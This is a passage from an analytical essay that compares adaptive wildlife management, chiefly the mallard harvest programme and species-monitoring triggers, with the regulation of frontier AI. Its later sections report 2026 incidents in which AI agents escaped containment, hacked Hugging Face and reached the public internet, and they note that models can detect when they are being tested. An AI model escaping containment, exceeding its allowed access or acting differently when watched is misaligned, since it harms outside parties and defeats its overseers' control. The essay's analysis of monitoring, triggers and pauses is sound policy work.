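| 2003 | 58% | 91% |
| 2007 | 60% | 90% |

The programme made fast progress in understanding how ducks breed, but almost none in understanding how hunting affects their survival. After twelve years, Johnson and Boomer, in *Adaptive Harvest Management 2007 Hunting Season*, still call the evidence equivocal on whether deaths from hunting add to natural deaths.

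Even the progress on breeding is less solid than it looks, because most of it came from one unusual year. In 1999 the four models predicted between 7.4 and 8.6 million mallards in the main survey area, and the crews counted 10.8 million. All four models were badly wrong, but those with weak slowing of breeding were less wrong, so their combined weight jumped from 55% to 85%. Johnson suggests that every model lacked some important factor. Bayes' theorem only divides weight among the listed models, so a poor model will get a high weight if the others are worse. Johnson also warns that a model can forecast well for reasons that have little to do with the biology it describes.

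Managers learned more from simpler questions. In 2002 the agency let seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It had predicted that this would raise the share of adult males shot by about 2 percentage points. The agency estimated the increase at 1.6 points after the first season, 0.9 by 2007 and 0.4 by 2024, the last too small to distinguish from zero. Managers were therefore able to correct a prediction that was five times too high, although the agency cautions that a reliable answer would need an experiment that applied the new dates at random and compared them with the old ones.

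Managers also learned by rebuilding their models. Black ducks have their own programme, which began with the hypothesis that competition from mallards was limiting their numbers. In 2023 managers found that including mallards did not improve forecasts, so they removed them from the model.

In 2022 the agency also replaced the four weighted mallard models with one that estimates how much hunting deaths add to natural deaths. The agency updates this estimate every year from counts, leg bands and the ages of the ducks that hunters shoot. The 2024 estimates imply that about 76% of adult males would survive a year without hunting and 69% survive a year with a liberal season. If every hunting death were additive, the second figure would be about 66%, and if none were, it would still be 76%. So the truth seems to lie between the two explanations people had argued over, somewhat closer to the additive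 one.

That estimate also warrants some caution. It draws on records going back to 1974, which include years with stricter seasons, but managers didn't choose those seasons at random. They tend to restrict hunting when ducks are scarce, and scarcity itself may affect how well ducks survive, regardless of hunting.

### Passive and active learning

Progress on hunting has been slow because every season from 1998 to 2023 was liberal, and so were the next ones. According to the agency's report for the 2025 season, managers still had no experience with the current moderate and restrictive options. They estimate the effects of those options from their earlier beliefs, adjusted for the results of liberal seasons.

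This is passive adaptive management, in which managers choose the season that looks best now and learn from whatever follows. Under active adaptive management, they would sometimes choose a season partly because it would teach them more. When calculating the table, a passive manager works out the best plan as if the current weights would never change. An active manager accounts for how each season could change the weights, and so gives some extra value to a season that would help distinguish between the models, because it makes better decisions possible later.

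How much managers can learn about mallards depends heavily on the hunting season they set. The next table applies the harvest rates the agency now expects to the 2003 models in which breeding slows only weakly, for a year with the ducks and ponds of 2000. It shows how far apart the additive and compensatory forecasts would be, and roughly how many such seasons it would take, on average, to raise the weight on the correct model from 50% to 95%.

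| Season | Gap between the two forecasts | Seasons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 18% | 6 |
| Restrictive | 10% | 15 |
| Moderate | 4% | 100 |
| Liberal | 1% | Several hundred or more |

The actual forecasts are consistent with these rough figures. Between 1996 and 2003, changing only the assumption about hunting deaths never moved a forecast by more than about 4%, while the typical forecast error was 17%. Counting ducks under liberal seasons would not have settled the question, however many years it continued.

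Experimenting with a restrictive season would have roughly halved the number of mallards shot and given hunters 30 days instead of 60. The results would have been useful only in years when they could change the choice of season. The mallard count stayed above 6.2 million from 1992 to 2024, and at that level the 2025 table gives a liberal season whatever the number of ponds. Someone who cared mainly about the harvest could reasonably have decided against the experiment each time. But the knowledge would be most useful when ducks are scarce, which is also when managers have the least room to experiment.

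The agency has come closer to active learning with pintails, another species of duck. Starting with the 2025 season, it let hunters take three pintails a day under some conditions, as an experiment. Managers will collect data until there have been three such seasons and then have two years to analyse the results. They chose this option partly to learn from it and partly because the Pacific Flyway wanted it, though the Mississippi Flyway opposed it while pintails were near a record low. But they agreed in advance how long the trial would last and when they would review it.

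### The lowest count since 1993

The 2026 mallard count was close to the part of the table that managers have never used. *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) reports 5.9 million mallards in the main survey area, 11% fewer than in 2025 and 26% below the long-term average. This is the lowest number since 1993 (Murphey, 2026, *Waterfowl Season Outlook*). Ponds recovered somewhat, to 4.8 million, but were still 9% below average.

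The decision table uses a slightly different population, which leaves out Alaska's mallards and adds those of the Great Lakes states. Each group had about half a million birds in 2024, so the table's count is probably also near 5.9 million. Under the 2025 table, with that many ponds, the season would become moderate if the count fell to about 5.25 million. Drieslein (2026), in *Outdoor Insights*, quotes the view that hunters are "a couple of steps away" from a moderate season, which is consistent with that gap. In September the agency was expected to recommend liberal seasons in all four flyways for 2027–28.

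Murphey's article, published by the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, reports on a panel of scientists and people from the hunting business. The scientists largely blamed several years of drought for the decline, and several panellists rejected the idea that current hunting rules had caused it. Drought is a good explanation, since ponds increase breeding in every model the programme has used. But the programme's record can't show how small hunting's share is, because managers have not tried stricter rules since the 1990s. If the population falls by another 650,000 or so, the moderate season that follows will be the first real test of that option, but it would do little to separate the effects of drought and hunting.

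The working group heard in 2023 that the branch that flies the duck surveys had lost 21% of its operating money, excluding salaries, since 2015, and that the agency as a whole had about half as many pilots as seven or eight years earlier. Representatives of all four flyways objected to cuts in monitoring. Cuts that made the counts less precise would further weaken each year's reweighting.

The programme has been workable because managers face the same decision every year, choose from a few options and get an independent count with a known margin of error. Anyone who wants to regulate frontier AI this way would need an equivalent of each of these conditions.

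## Checking whether frontier AI can be managed by learning

The duck programme has lasted longer than most attempts at adaptive management, so it is a poor guide to how they usually go. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, tried to count the others. In October 2011 they searched an index of scientific journals for articles with "adaptive management" in the abstract or keywords, or with both words in the title. They then narrowed the results to projects that people had carried out.

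| What the article or project had to do | How many were left |
|---|---|
| Mention adaptive management | 6,962 articles |
| Come from ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation | 1,336 articles |
| Emphasise it in the title, keywords or abstract | 316 articles |
| Claim to have put it into practice | 61 articles, on 54 projects |
| Report results in numbers | 27 projects |
| Compare the results with a model of the system | 13 projects |

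According to the abstract, 27 projects reported some numbers, but only 13 had published monitoring data. Only those 13 also compared their results with an explanation of how the system works, which is the point of the method.

Fewer than 5% of the 1,336 articles describe a real project, but many of the others discuss theory, so this isn't a failure rate. A fairer measure is 13 of 54 projects, or about a quarter. The article's table shows that only three of the 13 ran for more than ten years (the text says four): the duck programme, the Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam, and wolves in the Yukon. Another 58 articles described projects still being set up. The search may have missed good projects, because it covered journals, while agencies often publish their own reports, as the duck programme does.

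In *A systematic review of adaptive wildlife management*, Richardson, Mill and colleagues (2020) searched again in December 2017 and looked only at vertebrates. Among 3,992 articles, they found 56 separate studies that claimed to use adaptive management, and they checked each one for seven elements. Ten studies had all seven. Regular monitoring took place in 94% of the studies, but only 44% made forecasts, so most had no prediction that the monitoring could contradict. Only 25% used monitoring to improve their forecasts.

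Sixteen of the studies had set objectives and changed their management in response to monitoring. Eight met their objectives, four partly met them, three failed and one did not report the outcome. That is a respectable result, but the project teams judged their own success against objectives they had set, and the review does not compare the projects with what ordinary management would have achieved.

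### Why agencies seldom learn this way

Researchers rarely publish studies they have abandoned, so it is hard to find out why projects fail. Most explanations come from people with long experience of the work, such as Fred Johnson, who wrote several of the duck programme's reports. In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine start from two articles by Carl Walters, who blamed agencies for avoiding experiments, underfunding monitoring and lacking leaders to see difficult programmes through. They argue that agencies behave this way because officials have good reasons to.

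An official who calls a policy an experiment is admitting that it may be wrong, and critics will remember this if it goes badly, so it is safer to follow procedure and sound certain. Johnson and Pine add that agencies tend to promote people who do this, so over time the leadership becomes less suited to learning. Westgate and colleagues describe the same fear of admitting ignorance. They also point out that a good experiment may need treatments outside the normal rules, such as heavier logging or more frequent burning, which the law may forbid.

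Money for monitoring helps. Richardson and colleagues found that harvested populations made up about a third of the 56 studies, but about seven of the 12 that met a looser, five-part standard. Hunters and fishers have a direct interest in next year's count, so they have a reason to support the people who do it.

After decades of lawsuits over the Missouri River, Congress authorised a committee of federal, state, tribal and private groups to advise on the recovery of endangered species. The committee gave more people a voice and brought economic concerns into the planning, and independent scientists built enough trust for the adaptive management recommendations to move forward. But some members worked outside the committee to limit what the recovery programme could do. Johnson and Pine conclude that participation is necessary, but that the formal process must also withstand people who go around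 it.

As the level of Lake Powell has fallen and the water has warmed, smallmouth bass and other non-native fish have become more likely to pass through Glen Canyon Dam and establish themselves downstream in the Grand Canyon. Managers don't know how well the bass will breed there, how many native fish they will eat or which controls will work. Under pressure to act fast, agencies may ask scientists for a single authoritative forecast. Johnson and Pine would prefer agencies to write down the competing explanations, choose monitoring that can distinguish between them, and say in advance how each result would change their actions.

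### Seven questions to ask first

Johnson and Pine want agencies to screen a problem before calling its management adaptive. They take seven questions from the US Interior Department's 2009 technical guide and say a single "no" is a reason to consider another method. The answers below are for a government regulator that decides what frontier model developers must do before and after release. California is the main example because it has changed its approach several times since 2024.

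### Legal authority: partial

Managers can learn only from actions they have the power to take. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws give officials more information about what developers do than power to change it. In November 2026 the office of the Governor of California published recommendations, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that would let the state set baseline standards, order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of this is law yet, so California can monitor some of what developers do but can't restrict it in the way that managers in the duck programme can shorten the hunting season.

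The Interior Department's guide also warns against adaptive management where an agency controls only a small area surrounded by private land, because the effects of the neighbours' actions may outweigh those of its own. California is better placed, since several leading developers are based there, but it does not control developers in other countries or anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model. Other governments have often left gaps too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious-incident reporting, and 78 of them record that a rule is missing. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 AI provisions but only two on this subject.

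### A decision that recurs: partial

Developers release new models often, so a regulator would face the same decision many times, but each model differs from the last. Mallards in 2025 respond to hunting much as they did in 1995. In contrast, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the company's stricter safeguards, then could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4.

How much this matters depends on how much of the evidence from each release carries over to the next. If evidence from one release counts half as much at the next, a quarter as much at the one after that, and so on, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. A regulator who had watched a hundred releases would still have less than two releases' worth of evidence. If 90% carried over each time, the limit would be ten releases' worth.

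The guide does not require a manager to repeat the same decision about the same thing. A manager can treat many similar places once each and use the results from some to decide about the rest. Removing a large dam is hard to reverse, but engineers can learn from one removal before they decide about other dams in the same watershed. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back, but it can learn from the release before it publishes the next model, provided the two models are similar enough.

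### Values that people can reconcile: fail

Adaptive management needs an objective that people can measure and broadly support. Duck managers had one, the long-run harvest, but according to Johnson and Pine, they came to see it as a poor substitute for what people valued, which was taking part in hunting and enjoying it.

AI regulators have nothing comparable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats two problems as unsolved: how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm, and how to trade one objective against another when many effects are hard to quantify.

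The politics are also unsettled. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still thinks the governor should have signed his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

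The law was a compromise on what developers must disclose, not on how much risk is too much. Without an agreed objective, two officials could see the same monitoring results and disagree about whether the rule had worked.

### A finite list of options: pass

A regulator could let a developer release a model as it is, require stronger safeguards, limit the first release to a small group, delay the release or refuse it. Duck managers choose from a list of hunting seasons that is about as short.

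According to the guide, the options must also differ enough for monitoring to detect the difference. Two versions of a reporting form would not, but a limited release and a general release probably would. Some options still need a precise definition. California's recommendations describe recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor without human input, but developers could hand over the work gradually, so a cap would need a defined point at which it applies.

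### Plausible models of the response: partial

The guide's standard here is fairly lenient. A model can be a rough description in words, and officials should have one even when data are lacking, because they will otherwise act on assumptions that nobody has written down or tested. Johnson and Pine are stricter, and say that other methods suit deep uncertainty better.

Their advice fits the broad question of where AI is heading. The OECD does not attach probabilities to its scenarios for 2030, and current evidence can't rule any of them out, according to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. No regulator could adjust the weight on each scenario every year the way duck managers did with their four models.

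Narrower questions are more manageable. For example, a filter on dangerous requests might halve the number of successful attempts at misuse, or determined users might soon find a way around it. These hypotheses predict different numbers of successful attempts, so a regulator could find out which is closer to the truth.

A model of AI regulation also has to include how firms respond. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms respond to risk-based rules by splitting up products, moving work to other jurisdictions or passing risks on to their customers, so compliance can rise while the harm moves elsewhere. The argument is general and has no data on particular firms, but a regulator could test it against the explanation that a rule reduces harm. Incidents among regulated firms should fall in either case, but incidents elsewhere should rise if the rule only moves harm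 and stay level if it reduces harm. Testing this requires data from places the regulator does not control.

### Workable monitoring: partial

The most widely used count of AI incidents, in Stanford University's AI Index, rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives these figures and argues that they are severe underestimates, because firms have commercial reasons not to report incidents and the law requires them to report only those above a high threshold.

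A regulator would have trouble learning from such a count even if it were larger. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen in a year and people report 10% of them, so the count is 100. The regulator then introduces a rule that halves the number of incidents per user. In the same year, the number of users doubles and people begin reporting 20% of incidents. There are still 1,000 incidents, and the count rises to 200 even though the rule worked. Duck managers avoid this problem because their crews fly the same survey every year and know roughly what share of the birds they miss.

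Developers also hold most of the data. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but says California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

A 2026 case supports them. OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A regulator trying to learn how often models escape would need reports of events like this.

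Testing what a model can do is harder, because some models can detect when they are being tested. According to the guide, inaccurate monitoring can be worse than slow learning because it can favour the wrong explanation. Monitoring therefore looks workable for incidents if the law requires more reports, but not yet for dangerous capabilities.

### Freedom to change course: partial

California has changed course quickly by the standards of legislation. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026, amid alarm about AI systems that had gone out of control, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047. Two months later the state published its recommendations. The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which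 models had escaped from test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms.

The state can therefore revise its rules, but so far it has revised them in reaction to events. Nobody said beforehand how many incidents to expect under SB 53, or what number would show that the law was too weak. Westgate and colleagues would call this trial and error, which can look better than adaptive management only because it hides the uncertainty.

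Speed is the other problem, because the guide advises against adaptive management when a system changes too fast for monitoring to keep up. SB 53 was about a year old when the Hugging Face case exposed the gap in its reporting rules, and developers may replace the model involved before the gap is closed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* proposes reviews every three or six months. If AI can replace a company's human researchers by the end of 2027, which Lifland and colleagues think likely, that schedule allows about two to four reviews before then.

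Vague rules are easier to adapt than precise ones. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) defends some of the legal uncertainty in the European Union's AI Act because it lets regulators, developers and auditors work out in practice what the requirements should mean. In the meantime, developers do not know exactly what they have to do. A regulator who keeps the rules vague in order to learn should at least say when they will become more precise.

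### Mistakes that allow no second round

The seven questions leave out the guide's warning that adaptive management may be a bad idea if the worst possible outcome is unacceptable, as when an experiment might wipe out a rare species. Duck managers can tighten hunting rules after a bad season. But if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or if people could no longer control it, there might be nobody able to improve the rule afterward.

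Small risks add up over repeated rounds. If each round of learning carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one over 17 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%. A regulator would need very good reasons to run such a programme.

The guide still advises managers to compare the risk of learning with the risk of doing nothing, which may be as high or higher. It also suggests setting thresholds for stopping the management action before the worst case can happen. A regulator could, for example, learn about safeguards from a model that clearly cannot help with biological weapons, and keep stricter rules in force for any model that might be able to.

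### What happens often enough to learn from

The case for learning is stronger than the list of partial answers suggests, because a regulator can learn about particular practices rather than frontier AI as a whole. Developers review every model before release, often let a small group use it first, and frequently deal with incidents. Some of these events are common enough to provide evidence within a year or two.

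How fast a regulator learns depends heavily on which events it counts. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new safeguard halves the number of incidents or has no effect, and starts by giving each explanation a 50% probability. If the number of incidents varies by chance around a known average, the number of releases needed to raise the probability of the correct explanation to 95% is, on average, roughly 17 divided by the number of incidents expected per release without the safeguard.

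| What the regulator counts | Incidents expected per release without the safeguard | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 0.01 | About 1,700 |
| Serious incidents | 1 | About 17 |
| Serious incidents and near misses | 10 | About 2 |

A regulator who counts only disasters will never learn in time, but one who also counts near misses might learn within two releases. Counting near misses (the last row of the table) also works better when models change. If only half of what is learned from one release applies to the next, a regulator who counts only serious incidents never accumulates the 17 releases' worth of evidence required in the table, while one who includes near misses needs about three releases.

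That is a strong argument for a low reporting threshold. It depends mainly on the assumption that near misses and disasters have similar causes, so that a safeguard against one also prevents the other. This is plausible for models that break out of test environments, where a harmless escape and a harmful one may exploit the same flaw. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, where thousands of blocked questions from curious students are weak evidence about one skilled attacker.

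Regulators can also learn from many users at once instead of waiting for many releases. Westgate and colleagues recommend attaching experiments to work already under way, and cite a logging study that researchers built around normal timber harvesting. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could do something similar by giving a stronger filter to a random half of its users. Both groups would use the same model in the same months, so growth in use or reporting would affect them equally.

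The drawback is that half the users would have weaker protection for a while. This seems acceptable for a filter against spam or common scams, but not for one against biological weapons.

Regulators could also compare states. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, and the guide counts several places at one time as a form of repetition. But the same few companies are likely to be subject to all three laws and may follow the strictest one everywhere, in which case the three states would provide only one experiment.

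### Which decisions to manage by learning

Some of the regulator's decisions pass the screen, and others should go to a different method:

| Decision | Do similar cases recur? | Can the regulator see the result? | Can anyone undo it? | Suited to learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which filters a company-run model needs against common misuse | Constantly | Partly, if developers share data | Yes | Yes |
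| How long to limit a new model to a small group | At each release | Yes, from faults found before and after general release | Yes, by extending the limit next time | Yes |
| Which incidents developers must report | At each review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How developers must contain a model during tests | Often | Only if they report escapes | Usually | Yes, with a firm limit on what the model can reach |
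| Whether to allow publication of a highly capable model's parameters | Yes, but the models differ | Poorly | No | No |
| Whether AI may design its successors without human input | Perhaps only once | Poorly | Perhaps not | No |
| How much risk of a catastrophe to accept | No | No | Only before the catastrophe | No |

The first four need powers over reporting and release that many regulators still lack. They also need a measurable objective, which should be easier to agree on for one safeguard than for AI as a whole. Nearly everyone, including the developers, wants models under test to stay out of other companies' computers, so reducing the number of escapes could serve as an objective even if people disagree about other goals.

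When a decision fails the check, conservation analysts' advice depends on the reason. If people disagree about values, more monitoring will not help. The Interior Department's guide suggests conflict resolution. Johnson and Pine suggest multi-criteria decision analysis, in which people weight their objectives and score every option against them, as the crane experts at Necedah did. If consensus is out of reach, Johnson and Pine think decision-makers have to lead and limit how much influence one dissatisfied group can have. How much catastrophic risk to accept is a question of values, and an elected body should probably settle it, because no technical method can.

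A one-time decision still has objectives, options, explanations and weights, so an official can compare the expected results and ask whether a study beforehand would be worth the delay. But the official cannot correct the choice afterwards, so for a highly capable open-weight model the evidence has to come before publication. A developer could first offer the model from its own servers, where it can still withdraw access, and publish the parameters only if that period goes well.

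Where nobody can agree on the probabilities, the regulator can look for a rule that works tolerably under every scenario. Where monitoring is not possible, the guide's fallback is expert judgement and managers' intuition. These are weak substitutes, but they are better than a monitoring programme that gives false confidence.

If the worst case is unacceptable, the guide recommends including pessimistic explanations and attaching very heavy penalties to bad outcomes. California's proposed power to cap self-improving AI fits this advice, because officials could use it without first seeing what happens when AI designs its successors unaided. An unnecessary cap would slow progress, but a later decision could partly make up for that.

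Johnson and Pine would require an agency to answer the seven questions in writing, and a senior manager to sign the answers, before it calls any programme adaptive. They think this would stop most programmes that are adaptive in name only. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule at almost no cost, and officials who had to explain in writing why a mistake could be corrected might notice when it could not.

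## Agreeing in advance what a warning sign will trigger

A regulator who can correct a mistake still has to do so when the evidence arrives, and conservation agencies often fail to. *Counting the books while the library burns* (Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle, 2013) identified 34 species that disappeared from a site, a region or the world while people were monitoring them. In 14 of these cases nobody knew the cause. Only eight of the species had a management or conservation plan beforehand, and many of those plans came too late to help.

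In 2003 researchers began surveying 134 sites in Booderee National Park, in south-eastern Australia, where the greater glider, a tree-dwelling marsupial, was common. By 2005 it had clearly declined, and by 2007 they could not find any. Although another species of glider had disappeared from the park in the late 1980s, the new monitoring programme did not set a population level at which anyone had to act. Scientists later proposed returning some greater gliders to the park to find out whether owls or competition for tree hollows had caused the loss. The experiment would have cost about US$160,000 and never went ahead.

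Lindenmayer and his co-authors looked for failures, so their 34 cases can't show how often monitoring fails, or whether species do better when managers have a plan. Their check of 122 Australian recovery plans is more informative. Only five linked monitoring to a defined trigger, meaning a measured level that sets off an action agreed beforehand. One of the five covered the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat. Its trigger was a confirmed large decline. When it was met, officials moved the bat to a more serious category on the list of threatened species, but this did not save it.

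Monitoring can be useful without a trigger. Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever* (2026) describes a paper that lists fifteen reasons to monitor, including winning funding and building public support. Lindenmayer and his co-authors limit the criticism to programmes that exist to save a particular species.

### What a usable trigger needs

In 2022 the New South Wales Department of Planning and Environment published *Setting trigger points for evidence-based threatened species management*, a guide for the state's threatened-species staff. It mostly covers what to measure, what level should trigger action, and what action to take. The pipistrelle's history is a good reason to also set a deadline and name someone with the authority to act.

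- *Measure*: something people can track that moves with what they care about. If a species depends on the survival of young females, a count of all the animals may show the problem late.
- *Level*: a number. The guide tells staff to avoid words such as "substantial", because people can interpret them differently.
- *Action*: at least one for every level, with harsher actions at worse levels.
- *Authority*: a named person or body that can order the action.
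- *Deadline*: how soon the action must follow.

Some American states have a short early hunting season for teal, which are small ducks, and its length depends on a trigger of this kind. According to Outdoor Life's *Mallard Numbers Continue to Decline* (2026), the early season lasts 16 days if the spring count of blue-winged teal is 4.7 million or more and nine days if it is between 3.3 and 4.7 million. Below 3.3 million there is no early season. In 2024 crews counted 4.6 million. This was about 2% below the threshold, which is probably less than the survey's margin of error, but the agency still cut the next season to nine days. Frank Rohwer, the president of the hunters' group Delta Waterfowl, said this shocked hunters in Louisiana.

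A good trigger level also allows for delay. Suppose a population of 1,000 animals is falling by 100 a year, and managers never want fewer than 500. A captive-breeding centre takes two years to build, and because managers count the animals once a year, they may notice a fall up to a year late. They therefore need to start building at 500 + 100 × (2 + 1) = 800 animals. If they wait until the count reaches 500, they could have only about 200 left when the centre opens.

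The guide recommends a separate trigger for stopping an action, set higher than the one that started it. If managers step in when a population drops below 800, they might stop only when its average over several counts is above 800. Otherwise, one good year could end the action too early.

### How the mallard closure level moved

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has changed the mallard count below which it may close the hunting season. In 2003 the flyway councils, which represent the states, asked the agency not to close the season while mallards were fairly numerous, and it agreed to rule out closures whenever the count was 5.5 million or more. According to its assessment, closures above that level did not seem necessary for a sustainable harvest, and keeping the season open would have a negligible effect on other ducks in the region.

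In 2008 the agency stopped counting Alaska's mallards as part of the mid-continent population, so staff had to lower the closure level to keep the rule the same. The original level was based on 1985, so they first subtracted that year's Alaska count and got 5.25 million. Simulations suggested that this level would make closed seasons 70% more frequent in the Mississippi and Central flyways. Staff then looked for a level that would change the strategy less and reflect the growth in Alaska's mallards since the 1980s, and they recommended 4.75 million.

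The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2009) justified the change by noting that the strategy performed as well in simulations with the new level as it had before the population was redrawn. It concluded that the change would therefore have no greater impact on other ducks, and added that it could still close the season for a particular species.

The Alaska counts in the 2009 report allow a rough check. Lowering the level from 5.5 million to 4.75 million is equivalent to removing 750,000 Alaskan birds.

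| Alaska figure to subtract | Mallards in Alaska | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 count, the agency's first attempt | 0.25 million | 5.25 million |
| 2008 count | 0.53 million | 4.97 million |
| Average for 1990–2008 | 0.58 million | 4.92 million |
| Average for 1998–2005 | 0.76 million | 4.74 million |

The agency's figure fits the years around 2003, when it made the original agreement, but most other choices would have given a higher one. The agency didn't choose the figure by subtraction, so the difference isn't evidence of a mistake.

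The first new level would have closed more seasons because a boundary was redrawn, not because the ducks had changed. Staff dropped it after learning about the extra closures, which could look like a response to pressure from hunters, since the states had asked for the limit on closures. But staff published the figure they rejected, the reason, and the standard that the replacement had to meet, and the agency still prints all of this in its report for the 2025 season. We could better judge their motives if we knew whether they would have raised the level had the first attempt made closures 70% rarer. If so, they were just keeping the rule constant.

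The episode also does not show whether managers would keep to the level if mallard numbers fell close to it. Numbers have stayed well above it throughout, even in the poor count of 2026, so nobody lowered the level to avoid an imminent closure.

The agency now also sets seasons a year ahead, so it compares the level with an older count than it did in 2003. Staff are looking for a way to apply the rule that is closer to its original intent.

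### If-then commitments

AI developers have a similar idea, the if-then commitment. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. A frontier safety framework is largely a set of these commitments, and Anthropic published an early framework in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

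Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and name the bodies that decide and the documents that staff must prepare. The thresholds themselves are less precise. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold for weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. "Significantly" would not meet the New South Wales guide's standard, although such help is much harder to measure than the size of a parrot population.

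Anthropic and OpenAI have also adopted clauses that let them lower the safeguards a threshold triggers if a rival reaches a dangerous capability without comparable protection. Mengesha likes that Anthropic's clause is open and conditional, but points out that it relaxes a commitment.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its original policy promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. The third version no longer promises to do this unilaterally. It says Anthropic will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company argued that stopping while less careful competitors carried on could make the world less safe. That may be true, but the new condition depends on Anthropic's own view of its rivals, so outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company should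 stop.

The duck agency could show that its new level served the same purpose as the old one because it could simulate both. AI companies can't easily do this, and Anthropic did not claim that its new promise was equivalent to the old one.

### What the laws require

Legislators have turned some of these voluntary commitments into legal duties. The table covers the largest developers.

| Law | Main duties | What the law makes happen at a threshold |
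|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Whatever the company's framework promises, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking it |
| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Whatever the company's framework promises, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations |
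| The EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents; companies that sign the Code also define risk levels in advance | Signatories must not proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable, and the European Commission can order them to restrict or recall a model |

Under SB 53, California can punish a company that breaks its promises, but the company writes those promises and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include the ban.

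Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and its powers include ordering a company to withdraw one. But the Code is voluntary, its signatories set their own risk levels, and no rule specifies which test result would make the Commission act or how soon it would have to.

These laws also focus on models that companies release or use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, covers models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. OpenAI keeps its main commitments on the most serious risks in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. It said in its May 2026 announcement that some of those practices go beyond what the law requires. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that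 OpenAI will review at least every six months whether its reports for European regulators need updating. The two pauses below took place well within six months of each other.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for development to halt at that threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The pause was therefore partly the response OpenAI had promised,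 although the company presented it as time to raise its standards.

Some of the work stopped for longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the largest training run was on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems.

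OpenAI also adopted a much better trigger. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new monitors should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. The rule thus has a measure, a level, an action, people with authority and a deadline.

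A month later, on 20 September, a model in training reached the public internet through a gap in the company's network restrictions, when it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the alarm came within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the August rule applied to this run, staff should have stopped it two hours earlier.

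OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools. It had argued beforehand that the run was safe because the model could not reach the live internet. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that the incident had exposed a gap in those controls. It said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

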